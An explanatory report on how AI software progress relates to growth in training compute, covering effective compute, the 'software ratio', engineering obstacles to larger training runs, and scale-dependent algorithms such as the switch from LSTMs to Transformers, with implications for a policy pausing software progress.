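# Software progress per tenfold increase in training compute, and the capability spillovers of alignment research

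## Training compute, software progress and the ratio between them

Large language models and similar AI systems have become more capable because developers have used more computation to train them and have found better algorithms, data and training methods, which get more capability from the same amount of computation. Both have happened at once for well over a decade, so it is hard to tell what either would have achieved alone.

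The question matters in practice because governments could let training runs grow while trying to hold software still. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed something close to this, called Plan A. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* summarises it as a US-China deal that would pause software progress from about 2030 while the total stock of compute grew about a hundredfold by 2033. If bigger training runs bring some software progress with them, AI under such a deal would improve faster than the growth in compute alone suggests.

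### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. The numbers are so large that researchers count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so six OOMs are a factor of a million.

A language model first trains by predicting text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) helped establish that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, roughly as a power law. A simplified form is $L(C) = (C_0/C)^{\alpha}$, where $C$ is training compute and $C_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Every tenfold increase in $C$ multiplies the loss by the same factor, $10^{-\alpha}$.

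A scaling law like this describes one training recipe, and a better recipe has a lower curve. The same paper gives an example. Researchers at the time usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. The fitted curves predict that a model 2.7 times larger, stopped early after 7.7 times fewer updates, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute, without a new chip or architecture.

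The *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Here it is 1/0.35, or about 2.9. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain of a new method A′ over an old method A more carefully, as a function $f(C)$ such that A′ with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as A with compute $C$. The gain is written as a function because a method that cuts compute by a factor of 3 in a small run may cut it by a factor of 10, or not at all, in a large one.

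Multiplying the two contributions together gives the quantity that most of this literature works with:

**effective compute = physical training compute × software efficiency**

Software efficiency here means the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method. In the simplified scaling law, a tenfold improvement in software lowers the loss by the same amount as a tenfold increase in training compute. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used the same formula in its work on how fast AI might advance. Its example was that one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

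In an early estimate of this kind, OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) put the growth in physical compute for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 at 300,000-fold and the growth in effective compute at 7.5 million-fold, which leaves a factor of 25 for software. That factor is based on a hypothetical comparison between the compute used to train 2018's models and the compute needed to scale up 2012's models until they could do the same things, which nobody had done.

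"Software" is a slightly misleading word here, since it covers more than code. Epoch AI's tracking page, *AI software progress*, lists algorithms, data quality and training techniques. Data may well be the largest of these. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. At the largest size they tried, $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold. Their runs were tiny by industry standards and their benchmarks were easy, so the exact split may not carry over to frontier models. Still, a government that halted progress on algorithms but not on data would leave much of software progress untouched.

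Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3.5, and finds that it scored about one standard deviation higher on exams designed for humans. The post is openly speculative, but it gives a rough sense of how much ability a tenfold increase in effective compute adds.

### The software ratio

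Most estimates state software progress per year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for instance, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. A yearly rate is of limited use for the question about governments, because the policy would change what happens in each year. The more useful quantity is software progress per unit of compute growth, which the *software ratio* expresses:

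**software ratio = change in log₁₀(software efficiency) ÷ change in log₁₀(training compute)**

If training compute grows 100-fold while software efficiency grows 10-fold, effective compute grows 1,000-fold. Compute has risen by 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and software efficiency by 1, so the ratio of software progress to compute growth is 0.5. Each tenfold increase in compute came with about a 3.2-fold increase in efficiency ($10^{0.5}$). If the ratio stays constant at $R$, effective compute grows as physical compute to the power $1 + R$, which in this example gives $100^{1.5} = 1{,}000$.

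OpenAI's figures for 2012 to 2018 show software progress by a factor of 25 (1.4 orders of magnitude) and growth in training compute by a factor of 300,000 (about 5.5 orders of magnitude), which gives a ratio of about 0.26.

The ratio is calculated the same way whatever caused the software to improve, so it does not imply that multiplying training compute by ten will make software $10^{0.26}$, or 1.8, times better. The ratio can reflect the software that a larger run requires, the extra gain that a larger run gets from known methods, or progress that happened over the same years for other reasons. People often confuse these, and a policy of restraint would affect them very differently.

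**Required software.** *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that training with large amounts of compute is a sophisticated engineering challenge that takes talented researchers. Their work includes writing new software without which the run would fail, or would finish but produce a model that performs worse than the scaling law predicts.

The measured size of this kind of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose the old recipe, at 100 times the compute, would do only as well as the scaling law predicts for 67 times. A fix that restores the missing performance counts as a factor of 1.5 if the baseline is what the old recipe would have achieved, but as no progress if the baseline is the scaling law's prediction, because the fix only keeps the run on the curve. An estimate of the ratio that extrapolates a smooth curve for the old method will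 therefore miss required software entirely, however much work that software took.

**Known methods that save more compute at larger scale.** Suppose a technique from some years ago cuts compute 5-fold at today's largest scale and 10-fold at a hundred times that scale. A developer who makes the larger run gains another factor of 2 over the reference method without inventing anything. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that such methods can make software gains appear to grow over the years when part of what has changed is the size of the runs. The choice of reference method doesn't affect how capable the model is, but it determines whether the extra factor of 2 is credited to software or compute. It counts as software against an old reference, but if the reference already includes the technique, the gain appears as a steeper scaling curve and is credited to compute.

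As training runs grew, AI companies also hired more researchers, ran more experiments and paid for better data. Much of the resulting progress would presumably have happened even with smaller training runs. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. The software ratio for such a year would be very large because its denominator is close to zero, and it would be absurd to use it to predict what the next tenfold increase in compute will bring.

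We can't tell from the historical data how large each part is. As the Epoch AI essay also notes, observations of released models do not show what would have happened if someone had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold using only the techniques of its time. More recent and better data have the same limitation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (November 2026) published OpenAI's measurements of *perplexity*, another way of expressing loss, and proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, a sevenfold acceleration. But a plot of loss against release date shows the combined effect of compute and software, and separating the two would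 require at least the training compute of each model.

A more serious argument for treating the historical relationship as causal is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a growing stock of compute may itself produce better software. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds a model along these lines, in which compute is used for experiments as well as for training. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete, based on how long a human would need for them. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper calls one of its assumptions contestable because it rules out software progress that accelerates on its own. Even if the model is right about the past, it describes companies that are free to use new compute to search for better methods, and a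 policy of restraint would try to stop that use.

### What a policy of restraint could hold still

A government that wants to slow software progress can restrict research, the experiments that support it, or the adoption of new methods. If it also wants training runs to grow, it can't forbid the engineering those runs need. It also can't easily remove the growing advantage of a method everyone already uses, unless it orders developers to train with something worse. These two sources of progress set a minimum that the policy must accept. Software progress that only coincided with compute growth doesn't add to that minimum, because larger training runs don't depend on it, though it may be very hard to prevent in practice.

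Invented numbers show how much this matters. Take the earlier case, 100 times the compute and 10 times the software efficiency, and split the software gain as follows, counting required software against what the old recipe would really have done:

| Origin of the gain | Gain in efficiency | OOMs | Share of the software ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the larger run | 1.5× | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Known methods that gain with size | 2× | 0.30 | 0.15 |
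| Other research in the same years | 3.3× | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Total | 10× | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Under a perfectly enforced freeze on other research, efficiency would still grow 3-fold, compared with 10-fold historically. The ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.24, and effective compute would grow 300-fold instead of 1,000-fold. A forecast for the policy that used the historical ratio of 0.5 would overstate the software gain by more than a factor of three, and one that assumed no software progress would understate it by a factor of three.

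Even a strict policy would probably not restrict alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Buying time for this research is a large part of the reason for slowing down at all. Some of it may also make models more capable in general, which is called a *capability spillover*. The two effects could be hard to separate. Language models go through a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which they learn from rewards for good outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage where models learn to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A better technique for making models harmless might well improve their coding too. Any such spillover would come on top of the 3-fold gain in the example, and it would depend more on how much alignment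 research people do than on how large the training runs are.

### What the formula leaves out

Effective compute reduces everything about a model's training to one number, which misrepresents some important techniques. The clearest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the original. The implied gain of more than thirtyfold ignores the compute that went into the teacher. It also doesn't carry over to training better models. A company whose largest run so far used $10^{25}$ FLOP can use distillation to reach its existing level of capability with less compute, but it can't use another $10^{25}$ FLOP on distillation and expect the much better model that the formula predicts. Data sets that include many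 distilled models will therefore exaggerate how far software has moved the frontier.

Physical compute has become harder to count as well. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that pre-training, the text-prediction stage, once made up 90 to 99% of all training compute, so leaving out the rest mattered little. Developers now also use a lot of compute to train reasoning with reinforcement learning and to generate synthetic data, and regulations often leave this compute out. Uncounted compute is measured as software progress, which raises the measured ratio.

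Models also use compute after training, when they answer questions. A model that reasons for longer often answers better, with no change to its training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer can make up for one OOM less training compute with about 1.4 OOMs more compute at this stage, roughly a factor of 25. This substitution has limits, since performance eventually levels off and the best results still require a large training run. Some papers count techniques of this kind as "software". Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes them, along with scaffolding, the programs that surround a model and let it use tools or work in steps. It also assumes that software in this wide sense has supplied half of recent AI progress, which would mean a ratio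 of about 1 if progress is measured in OOMs of effective compute. That figure is not comparable with a ratio for training methods alone.

Finally, "a given performance" has to be measured on particular tasks, and models can rank differently on different tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, at 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering it scored 164 against Fable's 167. Two researchers who compared the same pair of training recipes on different benchmarks could therefore find different compute-equivalent gains, and so different software ratios, without either making an error.

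## Why larger training runs need new software

In the invented example above, required software gives a hundredfold larger run a 1.5-fold gain. To find a real figure, we need to know what goes wrong when a developer scales a working recipe to ten or a hundred times the compute.

OpenAI has publicly discussed one such attempt, GPT-4.5, which *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented as the company's largest model yet. By OpenAI's convention, a whole version number stands for about a hundredfold increase in training compute, so half a version is roughly tenfold. In a recorded discussion, partly transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company "wouldn't have been able to train" the model on "the precisely same stack" (all the software that runs the training) as GPT-4. One reason was that no single cluster of chips had enough compute, so the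 run had to span several. According to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-made summary of the same discussion, work started about a year before the run and involved hundreds of people.

Some of that effort surely went into making the model better, which is a different thing from making the run possible.

### Settings that do not transfer

In each step of a training run, the training program feeds the model a *batch* of text, calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss, and adjusts all the parameters a little. The *learning rate* sets the size of the adjustment. Too high a rate can make the run unstable, meaning that the loss jumps or keeps climbing, while too low a rate wastes compute. Developers call settings like these *hyperparameters*, and the best values change as runs grow.

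*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that, for a small model trained on 10.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size to the power 0.56. A developer who makes the batch ten times larger would therefore need to raise the learning rate about 3.6-fold. Leaving it unchanged would make it too low, and the common rule of raising it in proportion to the batch size would set it to almost three times the best value. The measured batch sizes covered only an eightfold range, so the tenfold example is a slight extrapolation.

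A developer can try many settings on a small model, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that such extensive tuning isn't feasible for a very large run. OpenAI instead built optimisation methods that behave predictably across sizes. It then fitted a curve to the losses of runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve, $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes the same approach for batch size, using small runs to choose the value for a large one.

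How much new software a larger run needs depends on what the old training recipe contains. A fixed list of settings will be wrong at a hundred times the compute. But if the recipe includes a reliable rule for choosing settings, preparing the next run may take only a few more small runs and refitting the rule to their results.

Training runs require judgement even with good settings. A member of the GPT-4.5 team said that the run's measurements often looked very bad and then turned out to be fine, perhaps half the time.

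### Communication and hardware failures

A frontier run splits every step among many thousands of chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) lists four ways to do this. Chips can divide the batch, the large matrices inside a layer, the sequence of layers, or the "experts" (subnetworks that each handle only some of the tokens). All four require chips to exchange results.

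When a developer splits a matrix multiplication across more chips, the data each chip must exchange shrinks more slowly than the arithmetic it does. If each chip gets a cube-shaped piece of the work with sides of length $s$, its arithmetic grows with $s^3$ and the data it must exchange grows with $s^2$. Using eight times as many chips for the same multiplication halves the sides and doubles the data movement per operation. With enough chips, they spend much of their time waiting for data.

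In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model of a three-month run on 2024 technology, data movement starts to reduce utilisation at about $10^{28}$ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time. Better connections between chips would raise that threshold by at most another factor of 100. Past that point, they argue, progress has to come from changes to the learning algorithms that allow larger batches and wider models with fewer layers. They say this may be quite difficult.

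Chips also fail, and larger runs use more of them. Hamamoto (2026) points out in *Behind GPT-4.5*, an AI-assisted write-up of the OpenAI discussion, that going from 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs doesn't change each chip's failure rate but makes failures somewhere in the system ten times as frequent. Suppose that each chip fails once in five years and that, with the same recovery software at both scales, the whole run loses 15 minutes to every failure. With 10,000 chips, there is a failure about every four and a half hours, and the run loses 6% of its time. With 100,000 chips, there is one every 26 minutes, and the run loses more than half of its time.

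Tootoonchian said GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what the company's stack could handle. For the next tenfold increase, he wanted fault tolerance designed together with the training workload, which might mean changing how the model trains as well as how the cluster runs.

Rare software bugs become common for the same reason. According to Hamamoto, one fault in the GPT-4.5 run came from the function for adding up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The function accessed memory incorrectly, but only on a code path that few users reach. Several seemingly unrelated symptoms disappeared when an engineer fixed the bug. The run needed that fix, but it was not a discovery about machine learning.

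### Batch size and latency

Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so more chips can process a larger batch within a step but can't run two steps at once. This hardly matters when batches are small, because doubling the batch size halves the number of steps without using more text. Beyond the *critical batch size*, larger batches use more text and compute while saving few steps. *Power Lines* (2025) defines the critical size as $B_{\text{crit}} = D_{\min}/S_{\min}$, the fewest tokens that can reach a given loss divided by the fewest steps that can reach it.

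Fortunately, the critical batch size grows with the amount of training text. *Power Lines* reports that model size makes little difference to it, and gives an earlier fit for a model with 302 million parameters: $B_{\text{crit}} = 22.91\,D^{0.47}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also cites evidence that the critical batch size rises with compute mainly because larger runs use more text.

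The critical batch size doesn't grow fast enough to keep the number of training steps constant. Under Chinchilla scaling, which increases model size and text in equal proportion, a run with 100 times the compute uses ten times the text. If the fit holds that far, the critical batch size roughly triples and the number of steps still rises 3.4-fold. Each step also takes longer, because data passes through the layers in order and larger models have more layers. If the number of layers grows with the cube root of model size, it roughly doubles, and the work that has to happen in sequence grows about sevenfold.

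Sequential work has a minimum duration, because starting a calculation and passing its result to other chips takes time however fast the arithmetic is. Epoch AI estimated the effect of this delay in a 2024 analysis of whether training runs could keep growing. Each layer requires four matrix multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Each multiplication has about 14 microseconds of unavoidable delay, which adds up to roughly 110 microseconds per layer, a figure Epoch rounds up to 120. A model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter in batches of 60 million tokens (the batch size GPT-4 is speculated to have used), needs about 230 million steps. A nine-month run allows a tenth of a second per step, enough for a little over 800 layers. Such a run would use about $6 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, the most that would fit into nine months.

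Slower links between servers lower the figure to about $7 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, while faster growth in batch size would raise it. Allowing for such uncertainties, Epoch AI estimates that latency caps runs on modern GPU setups at $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the barrier for a three-month run at about $10^{31}$ FLOP.

Current training runs are far below these caps. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate of about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for frontier pretraining. A run a hundred times larger would use $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. That is above the level at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect communication to reduce utilisation in a three-month run, but still 60 times below Epoch AI's lowest latency cap.

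Developers can also make better use of large batches. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during a run and used the result to start with small batches and enlarge them as training went on. A model with about a billion parameters trained this way took 43% fewer steps than in its original run and reached slightly better loss. The critical batch size followed a similar trend in a 7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that small runs can guide the choice of batch size in larger ones.

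### Shortage of good text

A training run with a hundred times as much compute needs ten times as much text, and the best text is already scarce. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public dataset, keeps about 1% of the web pages in its source and has 3.8 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens under Chinchilla scaling and would take about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train, which is less than the largest runs already use. Repeating DCLM-Baseline four times, after which the returns to repetition diminish, gives only 15 trillion tokens.

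Text of any kind is more plentiful. Counting images and video, Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by 2030, enough for training runs of $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP. The FLOP range covers more than three orders of magnitude because nobody knows how useful the lower-quality data is.

A member of the GPT-4.5 team said that OpenAI had mostly been short of compute up to GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 the shortage was much more one of data, at least for some kinds of data. The team member expected progress to come from accumulating small improvements in how much a model learns from each piece of text, "10% here, 20% there".

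Developers can also use the text that their filters throw away. Mohri and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, both unfiltered and after standard filtering. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low, but the best when there was enough compute to train a large model for long enough. Models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did better without any of the five filters the study tried. Large models even improved when the researchers added pages with shuffled words.

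The crossover takes more training to reach as the collection of text grows. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook filtered text after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. Extrapolating to a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that filtering will stop helping at around $10^{30}$ FLOP. Their samples were at least 24,000 times smaller than that collection, and they tested neither mixture-of-experts models nor later stages of training. Below that level of compute, filters remain useful. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that models trained on 172 billion tokens did significantly better on eight tasks when a filter chose the text than when the researchers sampled it at random. The two results are consistent, because training on the best text matters when a run has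 only enough compute to cover a small part of what is available.

### Shortage of reinforcement-learning tasks

Reinforcement learning needs *environments*, which are tasks with some way to score the model's attempts. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that a shortage of useful environments, rather than of compute, was holding back this kind of training in May 2025. It guessed that AI companies had enough compute for about 30 times as much reinforcement learning as OpenAI had used for its o3 model, and expected them to build environments quickly enough to catch up soon. This is an informed guess from a year and a half ago, and the shortage may have eased since.

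Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's data-related spending, which includes environments, is in the billions of dollars. Redwood Research doubts that all of this counts as software progress. A small program that gets models to generate good tasks resembles an algorithm, but paying thousands of people to write tasks by hand is more like buying raw material, because the tasks add to a stock and don't multiply the value of training compute.

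A developer can also postpone the problem by training a smaller model. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI did this with GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because the later stages of training a larger model would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments.

### Why small runs mislead

Developers would need little beyond careful engineering if they could test every fix with little compute, but often they can't. The GPT-4.5 team ran several large "derisking" experiments before the real run. By Hamamoto's account, they started from GPT-4's configuration and added one change at a time, checking whether each still helped as the scale grew. Changes that looked promising in small experiments often stopped helping or did harm at large scale. Deciphr AI quotes a team member who was surprised by how differently parts of the project scaled.

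The published evidence shows the reversal directly for filtering. A developer who compared datasets only in short runs would conclude that the unfiltered text was worthless and build a filter into the recipe, but at a large enough scale the filter would start to do harm. If filtering supplied much of the large gain from better data that Patel and Han measured in their small runs, some of that gain may disappear in larger runs.

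Small tests can also underestimate a technique's value. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers first tried it in 2019 on models too small for memory to matter much, and its value became clear only as models grew.

A larger training run needs some experiments near its own scale even if nobody is trying to invent anything. A government that banned those experiments to stop research would also prevent the developer from checking whether the old training recipe still worked.

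### Which fixes raise effective compute

Effective compute is measured in FLOP, but much of the software described here saves something other than FLOP. Merrill and colleagues' schedule, for example, cut the number of steps by 43% by putting more text into each step. This saves time, but the only compute-equivalent gain comes from the slightly better loss.

Oddly, better fault tolerance can lower the measured software ratio. At one point, GPT-4.5 had a projected finishing time of about two years, which came down to something workable as Tootoonchian's team fixed problems during the run. Suppose better recovery software doubles the share of time that chips spend on useful work. The developer can then put twice as many FLOP into the model in the same number of months, and anyone measuring the run from outside will record twice as much training compute. The software improvement is then counted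 in the ratio's denominator.

Other fixes only let the run perform as its scaling curve predicts, so they don't count as gains over the curve. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that GPT-4.5 performed as the company would expect from a tenfold increase in compute plus efficiency gains. Because that expectation already included some efficiency gains, we can't use the result to work out how much of GPT-4.5's improvement came from new methods.

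A useful test is whether a fix would also let a smaller run reach its old performance with fewer FLOP. Better synthetic data might well do that. A rule for choosing the learning rate would help a small run only if its settings had been chosen badly. Some methods for learning more from scarce text would fail the test, because they use extra compute on each token. They would increase the compute needed for a run with plenty of text, and would help only once text ran short. According to Hamamoto's account, the GPT-4.5 team expected to need such methods.

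### Does a larger run force any of this?

Tootoonchian's statement is good evidence that a tenfold increase required different software, but much weaker evidence that it required new research. OpenAI was trying to quickly train a model that would beat its competitors', using clusters it already had, and a developer without those constraints has other options.

The simplest way around the latency limit is to train for longer. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about layers and a fixed batch size, the largest run that latency allows grows with the duration to the power 1.5, so a run three times as long can be about five times as large. Epoch AI thought runs of more than a year were unlikely because developers would want to switch to better methods before then. If a government froze those methods, developers would have much less reason to keep runs short, and very long runs on old software could become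 sensible.

Developers can also accept some waste. If poor communication halves utilisation, a hundredfold increase in chips still delivers fifty times the compute. The table sorts the problems on this basis for a run 10 to 100 times larger than today's. The last column is an untested judgement based on the evidence above.

| Problem | Main effect of fixing it | Could a developer manage without new research? |
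|---|---|---|
| Settings that do not transfer | Keeps the run on its curve | Probably, with known rules and some small runs |
| Hardware failures and rare bugs | More useful FLOP from the same chips | Doubtful at the largest scale, though much of the work is engineering |
| Slow communication and latency | Shorter runs | Yes, with longer runs and lower utilisation |
| Shortage of good text | Better loss from a limited supply | Yes, with repetition and looser filters, at some cost in performance |
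| Shortage of reinforcement-learning tasks | More useful training after the first stage | Probably, by paying people to write more |

Software for handling hardware failures is the most likely to be indispensable, since a run that spends all its time recovering never finishes. Even this software may require years of patient engineering more than new ideas. Without most of the other fixes, a larger run would still produce a better model than a smaller one, though not as good as expected from the scaling curve.

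None of the sources cited here measures how much new software a tenfold increase in compute requires. To measure this directly, a developer would have to spend a frontier training budget on an old recipe it expects to do badly, and let engineers repair the recipe but not improve it. The result would also depend heavily on how much repair the developer allowed and which baseline it chose.

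## Algorithms whose advantage grows with compute

Some of the software progress that comes with a larger training run takes no new work, because it comes from *scale-dependent algorithms*, known methods whose compute savings grow with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that two of these algorithms account for most of the software progress it could trace in language models between 2012 and 2023.

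### How a fixed method produces a growing gain

Suppose that an old method trained with compute $C$ reaches a loss of $E + aC^{-\alpha}$, and a new method reaches $E + bC^{-\beta}$. $E$ is the *irreducible loss*, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. To find the compute-equivalent gain, we need the compute $C_{\text{old}}$ at which the old method would match the new one:

$$a\,C_{\text{old}}^{-\alpha} = b\,C^{-\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C_{\text{old}} = (a/b)^{1/\alpha}\,C^{\beta/\alpha}$$

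Dividing by $C$, the compute that the new method actually used, gives the gain:

$$\text{gain} = (a/b)^{1/\alpha}\,C^{\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds $\beta/\alpha - 1$ orders of magnitude of software gain. If the two exponents are equal, the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. The gain grows with compute if $\beta$ is larger, but if $\beta$ is smaller it shrinks and eventually becomes a loss, much as Mohri and colleagues found with data filters.

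Here $C$ is the new method's compute. The earlier definition of the gain used the old method's compute, which gives a smaller slope, $1 - \alpha/\beta$. The gain at any particular loss is the same either way, but comparing published slopes requires checking whether each uses the old or new method's compute.

The derivation also assumes that both methods have the same irreducible loss, so that $E$ cancels. If the old method levelled off at a higher loss, no amount of compute would let it catch up, and the gain would become infinite. The assumption looks reasonable for the comparison that matters most here, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found $E$ to be about 1.9 for every model family it fitted.

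### From LSTMs to Transformers

Before 2017, most leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. The Transformer replaced them and lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It first looks for that gain in very small models.

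The researchers ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an older or alternative version and measuring how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Normalising signals before each block of the network rather than after it reduced the compute needed the most, by a factor of 1.87. AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's update, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with a simpler update method. A newer way to represent word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

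These savings didn't multiply. Four newer components should have saved 3.55-fold, but together they saved only 1.33-fold. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplying the separate estimates gives 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The paper speculates that older parts fit badly into a newer design, so removing a component hurts more than adding it originally helped. Even with generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts models, the total at this scale is about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

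The researchers trained each type of model at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the results. They included the modern Transformer, the LSTM, and a "Retro" Transformer that used early versions of four components. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The researchers trained all the models on the same public web text and tuned learning rates for each type.

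| Model family | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the newer components save a roughly constant factor of compute. The LSTM improves more slowly. With $\alpha = 0.067$ and $\beta = 0.093$, the slope $\beta/\alpha - 1$ is 0.39, so the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 2.4 for a tenfold increase in compute and 6 for a hundredfold increase. The paper's direct comparisons agree. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible level and 29-fold at 2.5. By the fitted curve, a Transformer reaches those losses with about $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ and $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, which again gives a slope of 0.39.

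At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable model in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gives an extrapolated efficiency gain of 352-fold. A corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and training text multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the same calculation gives a total of only about 20-fold.

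Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) attributes a much larger total to the same research, 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. Part of the difference comes from the later end date. In the research paper, the compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, so two more years would raise its total from 3,360-fold to roughly 9,000-fold. The remaining factor of a bit more than two presumably comes from different curve fits, since Forethought also puts the Transformer's advantage at 2017 scale at 91-fold, while the current version of the research paper puts it at 77-fold.

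Forethought compares the 21,400-fold gain with a 155-fold gain for a developer who stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP throughout. The paper's current text doesn't give the 155-fold figure, but its fitted curves imply a gain of between about 130-fold and 180-fold, depending on rounding. Over eight years, a 21,400-fold gain is a doubling every seven months, and a 155-fold gain is a doubling every 13 months. Even the slower rate is a little misleading, because almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the single switch to Transformers.

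These totals depend on a long extrapolation. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, the largest Transformer in the experiments used about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. The power laws were fitted from $10^{16}$ FLOP upwards, so the fit covers little more than one order of magnitude and the totals extend it across almost five more. The points lie very close to the line, but that is weak evidence about what happens far beyond them. When the researchers held the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed and changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

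The paper also cites an outside estimate, from Josephson's team, that switching to Transformers cut the compute needed 20- to 50-fold at an intermediate scale of around $10^{19}$ FLOP. The fitted curves imply a reduction of more than 100-fold at that scale. Neither figure is precise, but if the extrapolation is already too high by a factor of two or more at $10^{19}$ FLOP, it could be much too high at $10^{22}$.

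Another weakness is that the result depends on a single baseline, the LSTM, an old architecture that researchers have put far less effort into scaling than the Transformer. The paper acknowledges that better settings might improve the LSTM's exponent, though it did test two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size. The models also saw only 128 tokens of text at a time, far fewer than a useful language model would, and it is hard to know in which direction this affects the slope.

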